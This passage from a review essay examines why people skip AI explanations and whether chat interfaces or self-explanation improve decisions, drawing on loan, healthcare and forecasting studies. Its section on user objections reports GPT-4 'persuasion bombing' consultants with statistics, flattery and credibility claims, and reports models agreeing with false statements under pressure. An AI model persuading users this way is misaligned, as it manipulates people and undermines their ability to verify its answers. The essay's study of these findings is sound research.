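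Later work suggests that the benefit depends on whether people can check the explanation. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely help people outperform an AI because they rarely let people verify its answer. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported that explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its right and its wrong answers. They also reported that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. An inconsistency, like the blue line, is a visible sign of a mistake. The LSAT experiment in the previous section also fits this pattern.

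A feature attribution is usually much harder to check than a path through a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect explanations, so their results may not carry over to feature attributions.

### When knowing is unwelcome

Some people leave information unopened even when it is free and takes a second to read. Economists call it *wilful ignorance* when people decline information because knowing it would make a preferred choice harder to justify.

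In an experiment published in 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had each participant choose how to divide money with a stranger. The participant could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or choose $5 for each of them. About 74% chose $5 each.

For another group, the researchers concealed what the stranger would receive. Participants could see that one option paid them $6 and the other $5. They also knew that the $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and that the $5 option would leave the stranger with the other amount. They could click a button to see the stranger's amounts for free, but 44% did not. Among people whose concealed amounts matched those in the original choice, only 38% chose $5 each. Many people seem to have preferred taking $6 without knowing whether they had hurt the stranger.

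In a 2023 meta-analysis of such experiments, with more than 6,500 participants, Linh Vu and colleagues found that on average 40% chose not to learn how their decision would affect the other person. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could remain ignorant than when the researchers told everyone.

Some people may decline the information because they don't care about the answer, not because they want an excuse. In the same meta-analysis, people who chose to find out were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received the information automatically, which suggests that generous people are more likely to seek the information.

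### Real loans and two ways of paying for them

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people avoid AI explanations for similar reasons. Participants recruited online acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They saw profiles of two real borrowers, with details such as race, gender, employment status and income. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk.

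Under the plan that Chan (2025) registered as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, a participant whose response was randomly drawn would determine whether the lender actually approved $10,000 loans for the two borrowers. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or approve both. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people and to exclude anyone who misunderstood what their decision would do.

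Chan randomly assigned participants to one of two pay schemes. Some received a $0.50 bonus whatever happened to the loan. The others received $1.00 if the borrower repaid, which gave them the same incentive as the lender.

Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating itself. One version of the explanation was only a vague description of how such a system works. Other versions added a feature attribution based on financial details, either alone or with race and gender. Chan produced the attributions with SHAP, a common method that calculates how much a feature changes the prediction on average when it is added to every possible combination of the other features.

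About 80% of participants opened the AI's ratings of borrowers' risk and about 45% opened the explanations for those ratings, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the December 2025 version of the paper. Participants with the repayment bonus were more likely than the others to open the ratings but less likely to open the explanations.

Summaries differ on the size of this gap. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary with the same title as the 2026 version, reports that participants with the repayment bonus were 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, more likely to avoid explanations. The Harvard summary of the earlier version gives about 10 points for a condition that drew attention to checking for unfairness. For the latest version, 8.8 points is the better figure.

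Altiorem's two numbers together imply that about 45% of participants with fixed pay skipped the explanation, compared with about 54% of those with the repayment bonus. So the bonus accounts for only about a sixth of the skipping in the group that had it. The rest must have other causes, such as the effort of reading or a belief that the explanation would be useless. These causes may still include wilful ignorance, because someone on fixed pay could also prefer not to find out that the rating depended on race.

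### Why race and gender mattered

Chan varied what participants expected to learn by hinting to some that the AI might use demographic details and to others that it might use financial ones. In another version, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even.

The gap between the pay schemes was largest when participants knew that the explanation could involve race and gender. It shrank when Chan described the explanations as purely financial, and it almost disappeared when demographic details were missing. If people with the repayment bonus had just been in a hurry, we would expect them to have skipped explanations about phone numbers just as often. The phone-number version is therefore the best evidence that they were avoiding what the explanation might reveal about discrimination.

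The people who skipped the explanation had something to lose by reading it. When an explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk rating, participants were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to treat the borrowers equally, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Altiorem reports that the result held after Chan accounted for participants' estimates of how accurate the AI would be, so those who overrode the AI probably had a reason other than thinking it was inaccurate.

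Even so, about three quarters of the people who learned about the discrimination didn't choose the equal option. It's hard to say how many loan decisions the extra avoidance changed. If the extra 8.8% of people who skipped the explanation would have responded to it like the average reader, the avoidance changed fewer than 1 decision in 100 (0.088 × 0.074 is about 0.7%). If they skipped it because they would have felt obliged to override the AI, it could have changed up to 8.8% of decisions.

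The experiment also does not separate two possible motives for skipping the explanation. A participant may have wanted to follow the AI without feeling guilty, which would be wilful ignorance. Or she may have expected that an explanation would make her override the AI and lose her bonus, and skipped it to avoid the temptation. In the second case, she would have thought that f in the formula was high, because she counted a rating as right if it predicted repayment. A larger bonus would then make reading *less* attractive.

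Researchers could separate these motives by offering the explanation after the decision was final. Reading it then could not cost participants their bonus, so those who wanted to protect the bonus would have no reason to avoid the explanation, but those who wanted to avoid guilt still would.

The example also shows that the value of an explanation depends on whose interests are considered. Overriding a profitable recommendation was a mistake for the participant with a repayment bonus, but it corrected the AI's treatment of a borrower it had marked down for her race.

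### Whether ignorance is a good excuse

Other participants could punish people who had accepted the AI's biased recommendation. In the registered plan, they judged a person who knew that the AI had used race, a person who didn't know, and a person who could have found out but chose not to. They could take away up to $10 of the person's bonus and paid 1 cent for each dollar they removed.

They imposed penalties equal to 13.3% of earnings on participants who had the repayment bonus and accepted biased recommendations. According to Altiorem, the penalties were 51% higher for people who chose not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the rating, but it doesn't specify whom they were compared with. If the comparison is with people who had no chance to know, the result shows that others distinguish deliberate ignorance from innocent ignorance. If it is with people who knew, the result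 shows that others consider deliberate ignorance worse than knowing discrimination, which would be more surprising. In a 2014 experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber, third parties punished wilfully ignorant people less than people who had knowingly chosen an unfair outcome.

On either interpretation, participants who left the explanation unopened were still blamed. They may not have anticipated how others would see that choice, or they may have cared more about how they saw themselves. A bank employee would have more reason to care how others see it, because her employer and a court might ask what she knew. That could make her more willing to open an explanation, or more anxious to leave no record of having read it.

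Users avoid explanations in this way only when the explanation could reveal something shameful and they gain from not knowing it. Those conditions hold for lending, hiring and insurance, but rarely for browser warnings or film recommendations. Wilful ignorance therefore can't account for much of the low use of explanations recorded in browser and search logs.

### Misjudging what an explanation is worth

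People may also leave an explanation unopened because they don't realise it would help them. Chan tested this in another experiment, which removed the conflict between profit and fairness. Participants earned money for correctly predicting whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the applicant "high risk", and the applicant had a two-year gap in employment.

Participants could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main feature behind the label. Each stated the most they would pay. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and got the explanation. Under this method, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the explanation is worth to you. A higher bid can't raise the price, but it might make you buy the explanation for more than it is worth to you.

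After the first bid, participants received a private note explaining that the applicant had spent the two years in an accredited training programme and hadn't been dismissed. They then bid again. Chan's registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), points out that the AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant dismissal, so it would have misjudged this applicant if the gap was the main reason for its label.

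The note made the explanation more useful, but the average bid fell by 25.6%. Chan attributes the fall to a failure of *contingent reasoning*, which means working out in advance what you would do under each possible answer to a question. Here the participant needed to imagine each thing the explanation could say and decide what to predict in that case. Suppose the only other possible reason for the label was existing debt:

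| The explanation names | Best prediction without the note | Best prediction with the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employment gap | Default | Repaid |
| Existing debt | Default | Default |

Without the note, the participant should predict default whichever reason the explanation gives, because a dismissal and a large debt are both bad signs. The explanation is therefore useless to someone who only wants to predict correctly. With the note, the right prediction depends on the explanation. If the AI's label is based on the gap, the AI has misinterpreted the gap and the applicant will probably repay. If the label is based on debt, the training programme is irrelevant and the participant should still predict default.

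An example with invented numbers shows how much the explanation could be worth. Without the note, the applicant has a 70% chance of default whether the label is based on the gap or on debt. With the note, the chance falls to 20% if the label is based on the gap but stays at 70% if it is based on debt. The participant initially thinks the label is equally likely to be based on either feature, and earns $1 for a correct prediction.

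With the note but no explanation, the chance of repayment is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%, so her best option is to predict "repaid". With both, she predicts "repaid" if the explanation names the gap and "default" if it names debt. She is then right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 75% of the time, so the explanation, which was worth nothing before, is now worth 20 cents.

Participants may have felt that the note had already answered their question about the gap, so paying to read more about the application seemed pointless. But the note was only about the applicant, so they still didn't know whether the AI had relied on the gap.

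Chan gave some participants a short tutorial that walked them through the two cases. Their bids rose by 23.7% after the note. A guided participant who started at 40 cents would have ended at about 49, and an unguided one at about 30. So people could follow the reasoning with guidance, but they didn't work through it unprompted.

The fall may have other causes. Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, and some people may have been less interested the second time. Others may have bid at first out of curiosity about the gap, which the note then satisfied. Neither possibility explains why the tutorial had the opposite effect, since the guided participants bid in the same order and saw the same note. But the tutorial may have hinted that Chan wanted higher bids, so the 23.7% could overstate how much people's reasoning improved.

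To separate curiosity from the desire to make better decisions, Chan varied when participants would see the explanation. Some would see it before making a final prediction, so it could help them earn the bonus. Others would see it only afterward, when it could only satisfy their curiosity. The difference between the two groups' bids measures how much people are willing to pay for better decisions.

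Chan's participants undervalued information that should have changed their prediction, but people can also make the opposite mistake. In a well-known 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. More than half said they would buy it if they had passed, and more than half said the same if they had failed. But when they didn't yet know the result, 61% said they would pay $5 to put off the decision until they did. Many of them were apparently willing to pay for information that wouldn't change what they did.

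The mistake in Chan's experiment is worrying because private knowledge is one of the main reasons to have a loan officer. Suppose she has spoken to the applicant and knows that the gap was for training. The bank's system doesn't have this information, and whether she should override its rating depends on whether it counted the gap against him. She therefore has more reason than usual to press "Why?", but she may not press it because she feels she already understands the file better than the system does.

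In the formula, d also depends on the user's private knowledge, not only on what the explanation contains, and the user has to estimate it before reading. Suppose the explanation lists a two-year employment gap as the main factor. A user who knows about the training programme will see the error at once, while one who assumes that the applicant lost his job will not.

### Do three motives cover it?

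Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2020 that people seek information for three kinds of value. *Instrumental* value is how much the information will help them act, *hedonic* value is how it will make them feel, and *cognitive* value is how much it will improve their understanding of the world. Each can be positive, negative or zero, so people may seek information, avoid it or be indifferent to it.

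Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) apply this theory to AI explanations in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, a position paper with no data. They argue that people estimate all three values badly, and they link each to familiar biases. For example, a user who trusts a system too much will see little instrumental value in checking it. A user who expects to feel terrible about bad news may skip the "limitations" section of a financial plan. A user who has worked with an assistant for weeks may think she already knows how it works.

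The maze studies support the instrumental part of the theory. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when accuracy earned them more money, and they gave up money for explanations that made the task easier. Chan's participants were also more likely to open the AI's ratings when their bonus depended on repayment.

The hedonic part fits the loan experiment less well. Beretta and Rinzivillo mostly have in mind information that makes people anxious, such as news about risks and failures. A high-risk rating that depended on race was unwelcome because of what accepting the recommendation would imply about the participant, not because it was bad news about her own future. The repayment bonus gave her a reason to accept it. Even if guilt counts as hedonic, neither bias that Beretta and Rinzivillo attach to hedonic value (unrealistic optimism and exaggerating how strongly one will react) explains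 why the pay scheme mattered.

The fall in bids after the private note fits more than one part of the theory. Participants may have misjudged the explanation's instrumental value, or the note may have satisfied their curiosity and lowered the explanation's cognitive value. The closest bias on Beretta and Rinzivillo's list is the illusion of knowledge, in which people underestimate how much new information would change their understanding. But that bias concerns people who think they already know the answer, whereas Chan's participants could have known that they hadn't seen the AI's reasons and still failed to work out how they would use them.

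A weakness of the theory is that it would have fitted a rise in bids equally well, since one could have credited the rise to instrumental value. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure what people expect to gain, feel and learn *before* they decide whether to open an explanation, and then see which of these expectations predicts the decision. Beretta and Rinzivillo leave open how the three values interact when the stakes are high.

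Their distinction between avoidance and indifference is more useful, because a click log records both as an unopened explanation. An experiment could separate them by making the explanation much quicker to read. Officers who had skipped it to save time should start opening it, but those who didn't want to know would have no more reason to open it than before.

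## Does it help to question the system in conversation?

There is little evidence that people make better decisions when they can question a system in conversation. Chat seems to make some explanations easier to find. But in experiments that compared chat with a dashboard or a fixed page of answers, people who could chat did not make better decisions, and those who chatted with a language model followed wrong advice more often.

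### What chat should make easier

A *conversational explanation interface* is a chat window in which the user questions a system about its outputs. Suppose the loan officer suspects that the system marked an applicant down for his new job. With a dashboard, she has to know that a feature attribution would answer her question and then find the right tab. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) point out in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* that people without training in machine learning find this hard and often passively look at what is on the screen. In a chat window, she can type "Did the new job count against him?" and then ask what the rating would be if he had held the job for two years.

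Chat should reduce the time and effort of reading an explanation (c in the formula under "Why do people leave explanations unopened?"). It might also increase the share of errors the explanation exposes (d), if a follow-up question leads the user to the item she needs. But chat doesn't give her a reason to ask about a wrong rating that looks right to her.

### Chat and a dashboard on the same loan applications

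*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most direct test, in which 306 people recruited online each judged ten loan applications. Participants read eleven facts about each applicant, such as income, loan amount and whether there was a credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's prediction, which was right for seven of the ten applications, and could change their decision.

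The researchers prepared five kinds of explanation:

- a feature attribution for this applicant, calculated with SHAP
- a chart of how one feature, such as income, affects predictions in general
- a counterfactual explanation giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- a what-if tool, in which the participant edited the applicant's details and saw the new prediction
- the path through a decision tree that led to the prediction

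One group saw the prediction with no explanation. A second had a dashboard with a tab for each kind of explanation. The other three groups got the same explanations through chat. In the *menu chat*, participants picked questions from buttons and drop-down lists. The *guided chat* worked the same way but steered participants towards the three features they had named as most important to their first decision. In the *language-model chat*, participants could type anything, and software based on GPT-4 chose an explanation and put it into words.

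| Group | Average time | Correct decisions | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 22 min | 62% | 76% | 70% | 43% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 86% | 85% | 71% |
| Menu chat | 52 min | 67% | 90% | 87% | 77% |
| Guided chat | 45 min | 64% | 85% | 85% | 74% |
| Language-model chat | 62 min | 63% | 87% | 93% | 89% |

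The fourth and fifth columns are calculated from figures that He and colleagues published. For example, the language-model group agreed with the AI on an average of 8.9 applications out of ten and decided 6.3 correctly. Both counts include the right predictions they followed, so the difference of 2.6 is the number of wrong predictions they followed minus the number of wrong predictions they rejected. The AI made three wrong predictions, so they must have followed 2.8 and rejected 0.2 on average. Rounding could move the percentages in these columns by up to about two points.

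Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. The gain from following correct advice and the loss from following wrong advice nearly cancelled out, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. No group did as well as the AI alone.

The language-model group seems to have followed wrong predictions slightly more often than right ones. The researchers' choice of applications probably helps explain this. The AI was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions, and those applicants probably looked like clear cases. Even people who saw no explanation followed wrong predictions nearly as often as right ones.

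On the strict measure of overreliance, in the last column, all four groups with explanations did significantly worse than the group without, and the language-model group did significantly worse than the dashboard group. The exact percentages are uncertain. People in the group without explanations switched to the AI's answer in 31% of all disagreements. That figure ought to lie between the separate rates for right and wrong predictions, but the published rates are 35% and 43%. The researchers averaged each person's own rate, and nobody could have more than three cases of wrong advice, so a few people may have moved the averages a lot. The language-model group's result is less secure than the others because the researchers recruited that group later, for a follow-up they had not preregistered.

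He and colleagues found no significant differences between their dashboard, menu chat and guided chat groups in how well people felt they understood the AI. On trust, people with a dashboard or one of the two menu-based chats found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but chat and the dashboard did not differ significantly. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that chat can bring better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard.

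Chat was also slower. The menu chat group took 18 minutes longer than the dashboard group, nearly two extra minutes per application, for the same five explanations. The language-model group may have spent some of its extra time waiting for replies, since the software called the model an average of 13 times per application.

### What people typed

Participants in the chat groups had to see at least two different kinds of explanation before the system let them move on. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people use a chat window, but it did not measure how often they would choose to open it.

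The 61 people in the language-model group typed 1,946 queries, or about three per application. Around 40% were based on the five questions suggested on the screen. The rest included greetings and requests for the chatbot's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. The answer to that question is a second recommendation, and if the chatbot bases it on the AI's prediction, the participant may mistake it for independent support.

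Few participants requested more than three explanations for an application, and after seeing one kind they tended to move on to another. This could be sensible exploration. But chat was supposed to lead users to follow up on answers that bothered them, and there is little sign of that in these records.

People's choices also depended on how the interface presented the options. Participants in the menu and guided chats opened the chart showing how a feature works in general about 14 times each over the ten applications, compared with 3.6 times in the language-model group. He and colleagues suspect this is because the menus always listed the questions in the same order, while the language-model chat shuffled its suggestions. The general chart resembles Dhaliwal's feedforward explanations, which can't reveal a mistake about a particular applicant. Putting it first may therefore draw people away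 from explanations of the case they are deciding.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that explanations increased overreliance through the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion in 2002, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying.

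A user could have the same experience with an AI. She reads that it based a rating on income and credit history, feels she understands how it works, and trusts its next rating more. But she might have no idea how it would rate someone with a high income and no credit history.

But He and colleagues inferred the illusion without measuring it, which would have required comparing how well people thought they understood the AI with how well they actually did. They used a questionnaire to measure perceived understanding, but their published comparison of the answers leaves out the language-model group, where they think the illusion was strongest. To measure actual understanding, they asked participants to name three features that mattered to their own decision, then checked whether those features mattered most to the AI. A participant who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would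 have scored badly.

On that check, the language-model group did significantly worse than the other groups that had explanations, although its members had opened more feature attributions than people in the other chats. This would fit with fluent answers making people feel they understood when they didn't.

The correlations fit less well with the idea that a false sense of understanding is to blame. People who felt that they understood the important features were less likely to stick to a right answer against wrong advice (a correlation of −0.29), but so were people whose features matched the AI's (−0.30). If the match reflects real understanding, it should have protected them better. But it may only show who thinks like the AI, in which case it is little evidence for or against the illusion.

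A simpler possibility is that the five kinds of explanation just persuaded people, regardless of what people believed about their own understanding. None of the five gives independent evidence about whether the applicant is creditworthy. The written rationales seem to have persuaded Lane and colleagues' evaluators in the same way.

### When the system's mistakes were visible

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, set up a task in which explanations could expose a model's mistakes. In this pilot, 42 people with work experience predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour. They had help from a model that the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on too little data. Charts showed how each feature affected the model's prediction, and some of these effects were plainly implausible, such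 as strong wind increasing the expected number of rentals.

Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number after each one. During practice, some could question a language model about the charts, while the others had a fixed page of questions and answers. Then everyone predicted new cases without either aid, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

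| | Model alone or guessing | Fixed page | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 120.6 | 97.9 | 100.7 |
| Questions right about how the model works | 20% | 47% | 50% |
| Questions right about where the model fails | 17% | 31% | 34% |

Both groups beat the model, with an average error of 99 across the two groups, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Kruschel and colleagues describe engagement with the help as modest, but they don't report how many questions people asked or how often they opened the fixed page. If most people hardly used either, the experiment compared two forms of help that had little effect.

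They also write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, which seems too confident. Based on the published test, the difference in average error could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 rentals in favour of chat to about 15 in favour of the fixed page. An advantage of 10 would matter, since people beat the model by only about 21.

The study also had no group without the explanatory charts, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the improvement over the model. Other things could also have helped. The researchers had told participants that the model was imperfect, and participants saw the right answer after every practice case. Anyone who had cycled in a strong wind also had relevant knowledge that the model lacked.

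Even so, the comparison with the loan experiment suggests that being able to chat mattered much less than whether there were visible flaws to find. People who studied charts with visible flaws ended up more accurate than the model, while people who studied explanations of plausible mistakes accepted the mistakes.

### Finding the answer about the right patient

Barbu and colleagues tested the claim that chat saves users from having to find the right dashboard panel. Their chat tool, the Explainability Assistant, answers questions about a model that predicts heart disease. They compared it with a dashboard that offers the same three kinds of explanation. Ten people with healthcare backgrounds responded, but the researchers rejected five of them for signs of improper AI assistance or other unethical participation, leaving five with usable responses.

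Chat and the dashboard differed most clearly when participants had to name the feature that contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. With chat, four of the five correctly named the patient's resting blood pressure. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that matters most across *all* patients, because the charts for one patient and for everyone were next to each other. Two of them said they weren't sure which chart applied. A doctor who made this mistake would check the wrong fact about her patient, so chat's advantage matters, although the two questions concerned different patients and the sample is tiny.

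Most participants also found chat easier and clearer than the dashboard, typically by two points on a five-point scale. Overall, they did not trust chat more. All three interviewees wanted both in a single tool.

However, the researchers had written the questions. Participants showed that they could get an answer once they knew what to ask, but working out what to ask is harder.

Chat also caused a confusion that the dashboard did not. When asked to describe the model behind the predictions, one participant named Gemini, the language model running the chat. The predictor was a small decision tree. A user who makes this mistake might trust a weak predictor because she knows Gemini is good, or distrust a sound one because she has seen Gemini make things up.

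The language model can also misread a question. Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 requests and counted how often each one called the right function with the right details. The best model did so for 90% of requests, and the version of Gemini used in the study did so for 87%. On 15 requests that conflicted with something earlier in the conversation, Gemini got only two right. When a user did not say which patient she meant, some of the models picked patient 0 or 1 without telling her, so she would read an accurate explanation of the prediction for a different patient.

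The Explainability Assistant limits one of these risks. Its language model chooses which explanation to fetch but isn't given the result, which the program displays through a fixed template. The model therefore can't embellish the explanation, as the one in the loan experiment could. Users who check which function the model called can rephrase the question if it chose the wrong one.

### What people leave out when they ask a chatbot

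General chatbots have no panels to search, so the user depends entirely on what she types. A randomised study by Bean and colleagues suggests that the results can be poor. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the study gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and that people with a model did no better than a control group without one.

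The models had the necessary knowledge, so something must have gone wrong between the scenario and the person's answer. The person may have left out a symptom, the model may not have asked about it, or the model may have named the right condition among several and the person picked another. The two percentages don't show how much each of these contributed.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* emphasizes the first two. When a model takes a medical test alone, it gets a case that someone has already written up, with the relevant facts picked out. A patient has no such summary, so in an ordinary consultation the doctor produces one by asking questions. She finds out what worries the patient most, tests the patient's own idea of what is wrong, and turns a rambling story into a case.

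Something similar can happen to the loan officer who knows that an applicant's employment gap was for training. If she asks the chat window about his rating without mentioning the course, the reply will describe the gap as a warning sign, and it will sound reasonable. To bring up the course, she has to realise that it matters, which Chan's participants usually failed to do unprompted.

The three models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with members of the public and the models of 2026. Tests without users are a poor substitute. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on how urgently patients needed care, and found that the failure rate depended partly on the format of the test. The older models' score of 94.9% left little room for improvement in medical knowledge,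 so any large gain will have to come from the conversation. Better models might, for example, handle incomplete descriptions better.

### What happens when the user objects

A user who suspects a mistake can challenge the chatbot. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

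When consultants questioned GPT-4's output, it first added more statistics and information to support its original conclusion. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be more careful, but the conclusion stayed the same. If they still objected, its replies used a wider range of tactics, including claims about its credibility, restated logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

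Walsh puts the number of consultants at 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so they may be a subset of the 244. If so, only about 30% of the consultants tried to check the output by questioning it.

The study shows how GPT-4 replied, but neither account includes how often consultants gave in when they had been right. A system that gives reasons when asked is also doing roughly what it should, if its conclusion is correct. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer and notes that the study used a model from 2023.

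Other models have had the opposite fault of agreeing too readily. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* describes a University of Arizona test in which researchers repeated false statements to seven models up to 50 times. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of 100 statements at first but later agreed with 18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed in only 0.08% of exchanges. DeepSeek-R1's rate of agreement rose from 1% to 22.2% under more argumentative pressure. When asked to reconsider their own mistakes, four of the seven models, including GPT-4o, corrected all of them, while GPT-3.5 corrected only 32%. So challenging a model sometimes gets it to correct a mistake, though these models are also out of date.

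A chatbot's reply to a challenge is useful only if it helps the user tell right answers from wrong ones. She learns nothing from the reply if the chatbot always defends its answers or always backs down. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and the user challenges every one. It backs down on 6 of the 10 wrong answers but only 18 of the 90 right ones. If she rejects all 24 answers it withdraws, she will discard three right answers for each wrong one. Of the 76 answers it defends, 4 are wrong, so a firm defence lowers the chance of error from 10% to about 5%.

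She could do better by asking for something she can check elsewhere, such as the applicant's credit record. Walsh similarly recommends that employees verify facts outside the chat.

Newer models may be harder to argue with. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The advantage seemed to come from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human message length and speed. Persuasion was the goal of these conversations, so they don't show that a model will try to persuade a user who only asks for its reasons. They do suggest that GPT-4's first tactic, adding more statistics, is effective.

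### Could the assistant ask the questions?

If users don't know what to ask or mention, the obvious reply is that the assistant should ask *them*. Doctors do this routinely, and a language model has the medical knowledge to do it too. (Systems that question users to make them reason come under "Does it help to make people explain things to themselves?".)

So far, models often fail to ask for the information they need. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on conversations in which a patient reveals information gradually. At each point the model had to choose what the patient should do next, and sometimes the right choice was to ask for more information. A short instruction about the task improved the overall scores of 10 of the models, but even with it, the 11 models asked for more information only 33.5% of the time when that was the right choice. They often recommended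 care before getting the details they needed.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* offers the explanation that training teaches a model to continue the text in front of it but not to detect what is missing, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned.

Asking questions isn't enough if the model doesn't use the answers. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations about how urgently patients needed care, models stuck to the patient's first complaint and failed to account for later evidence.

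The guided chat in He and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing an explanation assistant that asks users questions, and it did no better than the ordinary menu chat. Its prompts sent people back to the features they had already considered important, which encourages positive testing. Prompting them to look at a different feature might have been more useful.

Models do better when missing information is easy to detect. Barbu and colleagues included 34 requests that lacked a necessary detail, such as the patient's number. The two best models handled 91% of them correctly, but the worst handled only 50%. The program listed what each function required, so the model could check each request against that list. A chatbot has no similar list for identifying which symptoms a patient has forgotten to mention.

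A bank could write such a list for its loan officers. Whenever an employment gap weighed heavily in a rating, the assistant would prompt the officer to give the reason if they knew it, and the officer who knew about the training course could mention it. No one has published a trial of this kind of assistant with real users. It would work only for missing knowledge that the designer had anticipated.

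## Does it help to make people explain things to themselves?

Making people explain things to themselves usually helps them learn, but it is less clear whether this helps them catch an automated system's mistakes. Two of the best-known experiments with decision aids used a system that was always right, so they could not test this. People who explain a false belief to themselves may also end up holding it more firmly.

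### What students gain from explaining

In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues published a study of students who thought aloud while they read worked examples in a physics textbook, then solved problems on their own. The students who solved more problems had explained more of the examples to themselves, for instance by working out why a particular force appeared in a diagram. They also noticed more often when they didn't understand something. But the study compared only a handful of students. Nobody told them to explain anything, either, so students who were already better at physics may have explained more.

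In 1994, Chi and other colleagues prompted fourteen eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a passage about blood circulation after reading it, and had ten others read the passage twice. Test scores rose by about 32 percentage points in the first group and 22 in the second. The prompted students also spent much longer on the passage, which may account for part of the difference.

In 2018, Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons between students who were prompted to explain material to themselves and students who weren't. The prompted students did better by 0.55 standard deviations on average, which would put the average prompted student ahead of about 71% of the others. The advantage was smaller, roughly 0.35, when the comparison group received a ready-made explanation. That figure is more relevant to automated systems, because the usual alternative to making a loan officer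 explain a rating is to show her an explanation of it.

The circulation passage shows how the effect works. It describes a wall that divides the heart lengthwise, with the right side pumping blood to the lungs and the left side pumping it to the rest of the body. It doesn't give the reason for the wall, so a student who has to explain the sentence must infer one, perhaps that the wall keeps two streams of blood apart. This conflicts with what many students believe at first, that blood makes a single loop from the heart to the body and back. He then has to add a second loop, through the lungs. A student who only reads the sentence can keep believing in the single loop and never notice the conflict.

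A loan officer could go through the same steps. Asked why an applicant might be risky, she writes "existing debt", realises that she doesn't know how much he still owes, and opens his credit record. She sees that he paid off the debt last year and changes her mind. Without the record, she would have kept the wrong rating and had a plausible explanation for it.

### Explaining something that isn't true

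Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder showed in 2013 that explaining things to yourself can impair learning. In two experiments, people learned to sort items into categories, and some of them had to explain why each item belonged in its category. Explaining made people look for a broad pattern. When the pattern had exceptions, the people who had to explain learned the categories less well than the others, because they kept applying the pattern where it failed.

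People can also keep believing an explanation after learning that the evidence for it was false. In experiments that Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross published in 1980, students read two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then revealed that they had made the cases up. Many students still believed in the connection, and the results suggested that this was partly because they had worked out a reason for it. Someone who has decided that risk-takers act faster in a fire still has that argument after learning that the case studies were invented.

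The wording of a prompt therefore matters. "Why is this applicant high risk?" assumes the rating is correct, and almost every loan file contains something that could justify it. An officer who already distrusts self-employed applicants will answer easily and feel more certain. Answering "What would you expect to see in the file if the rating were wrong?" takes the same kind of effort but leads her to look for information that could contradict her view.

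### Giving the explanation without the recommendation

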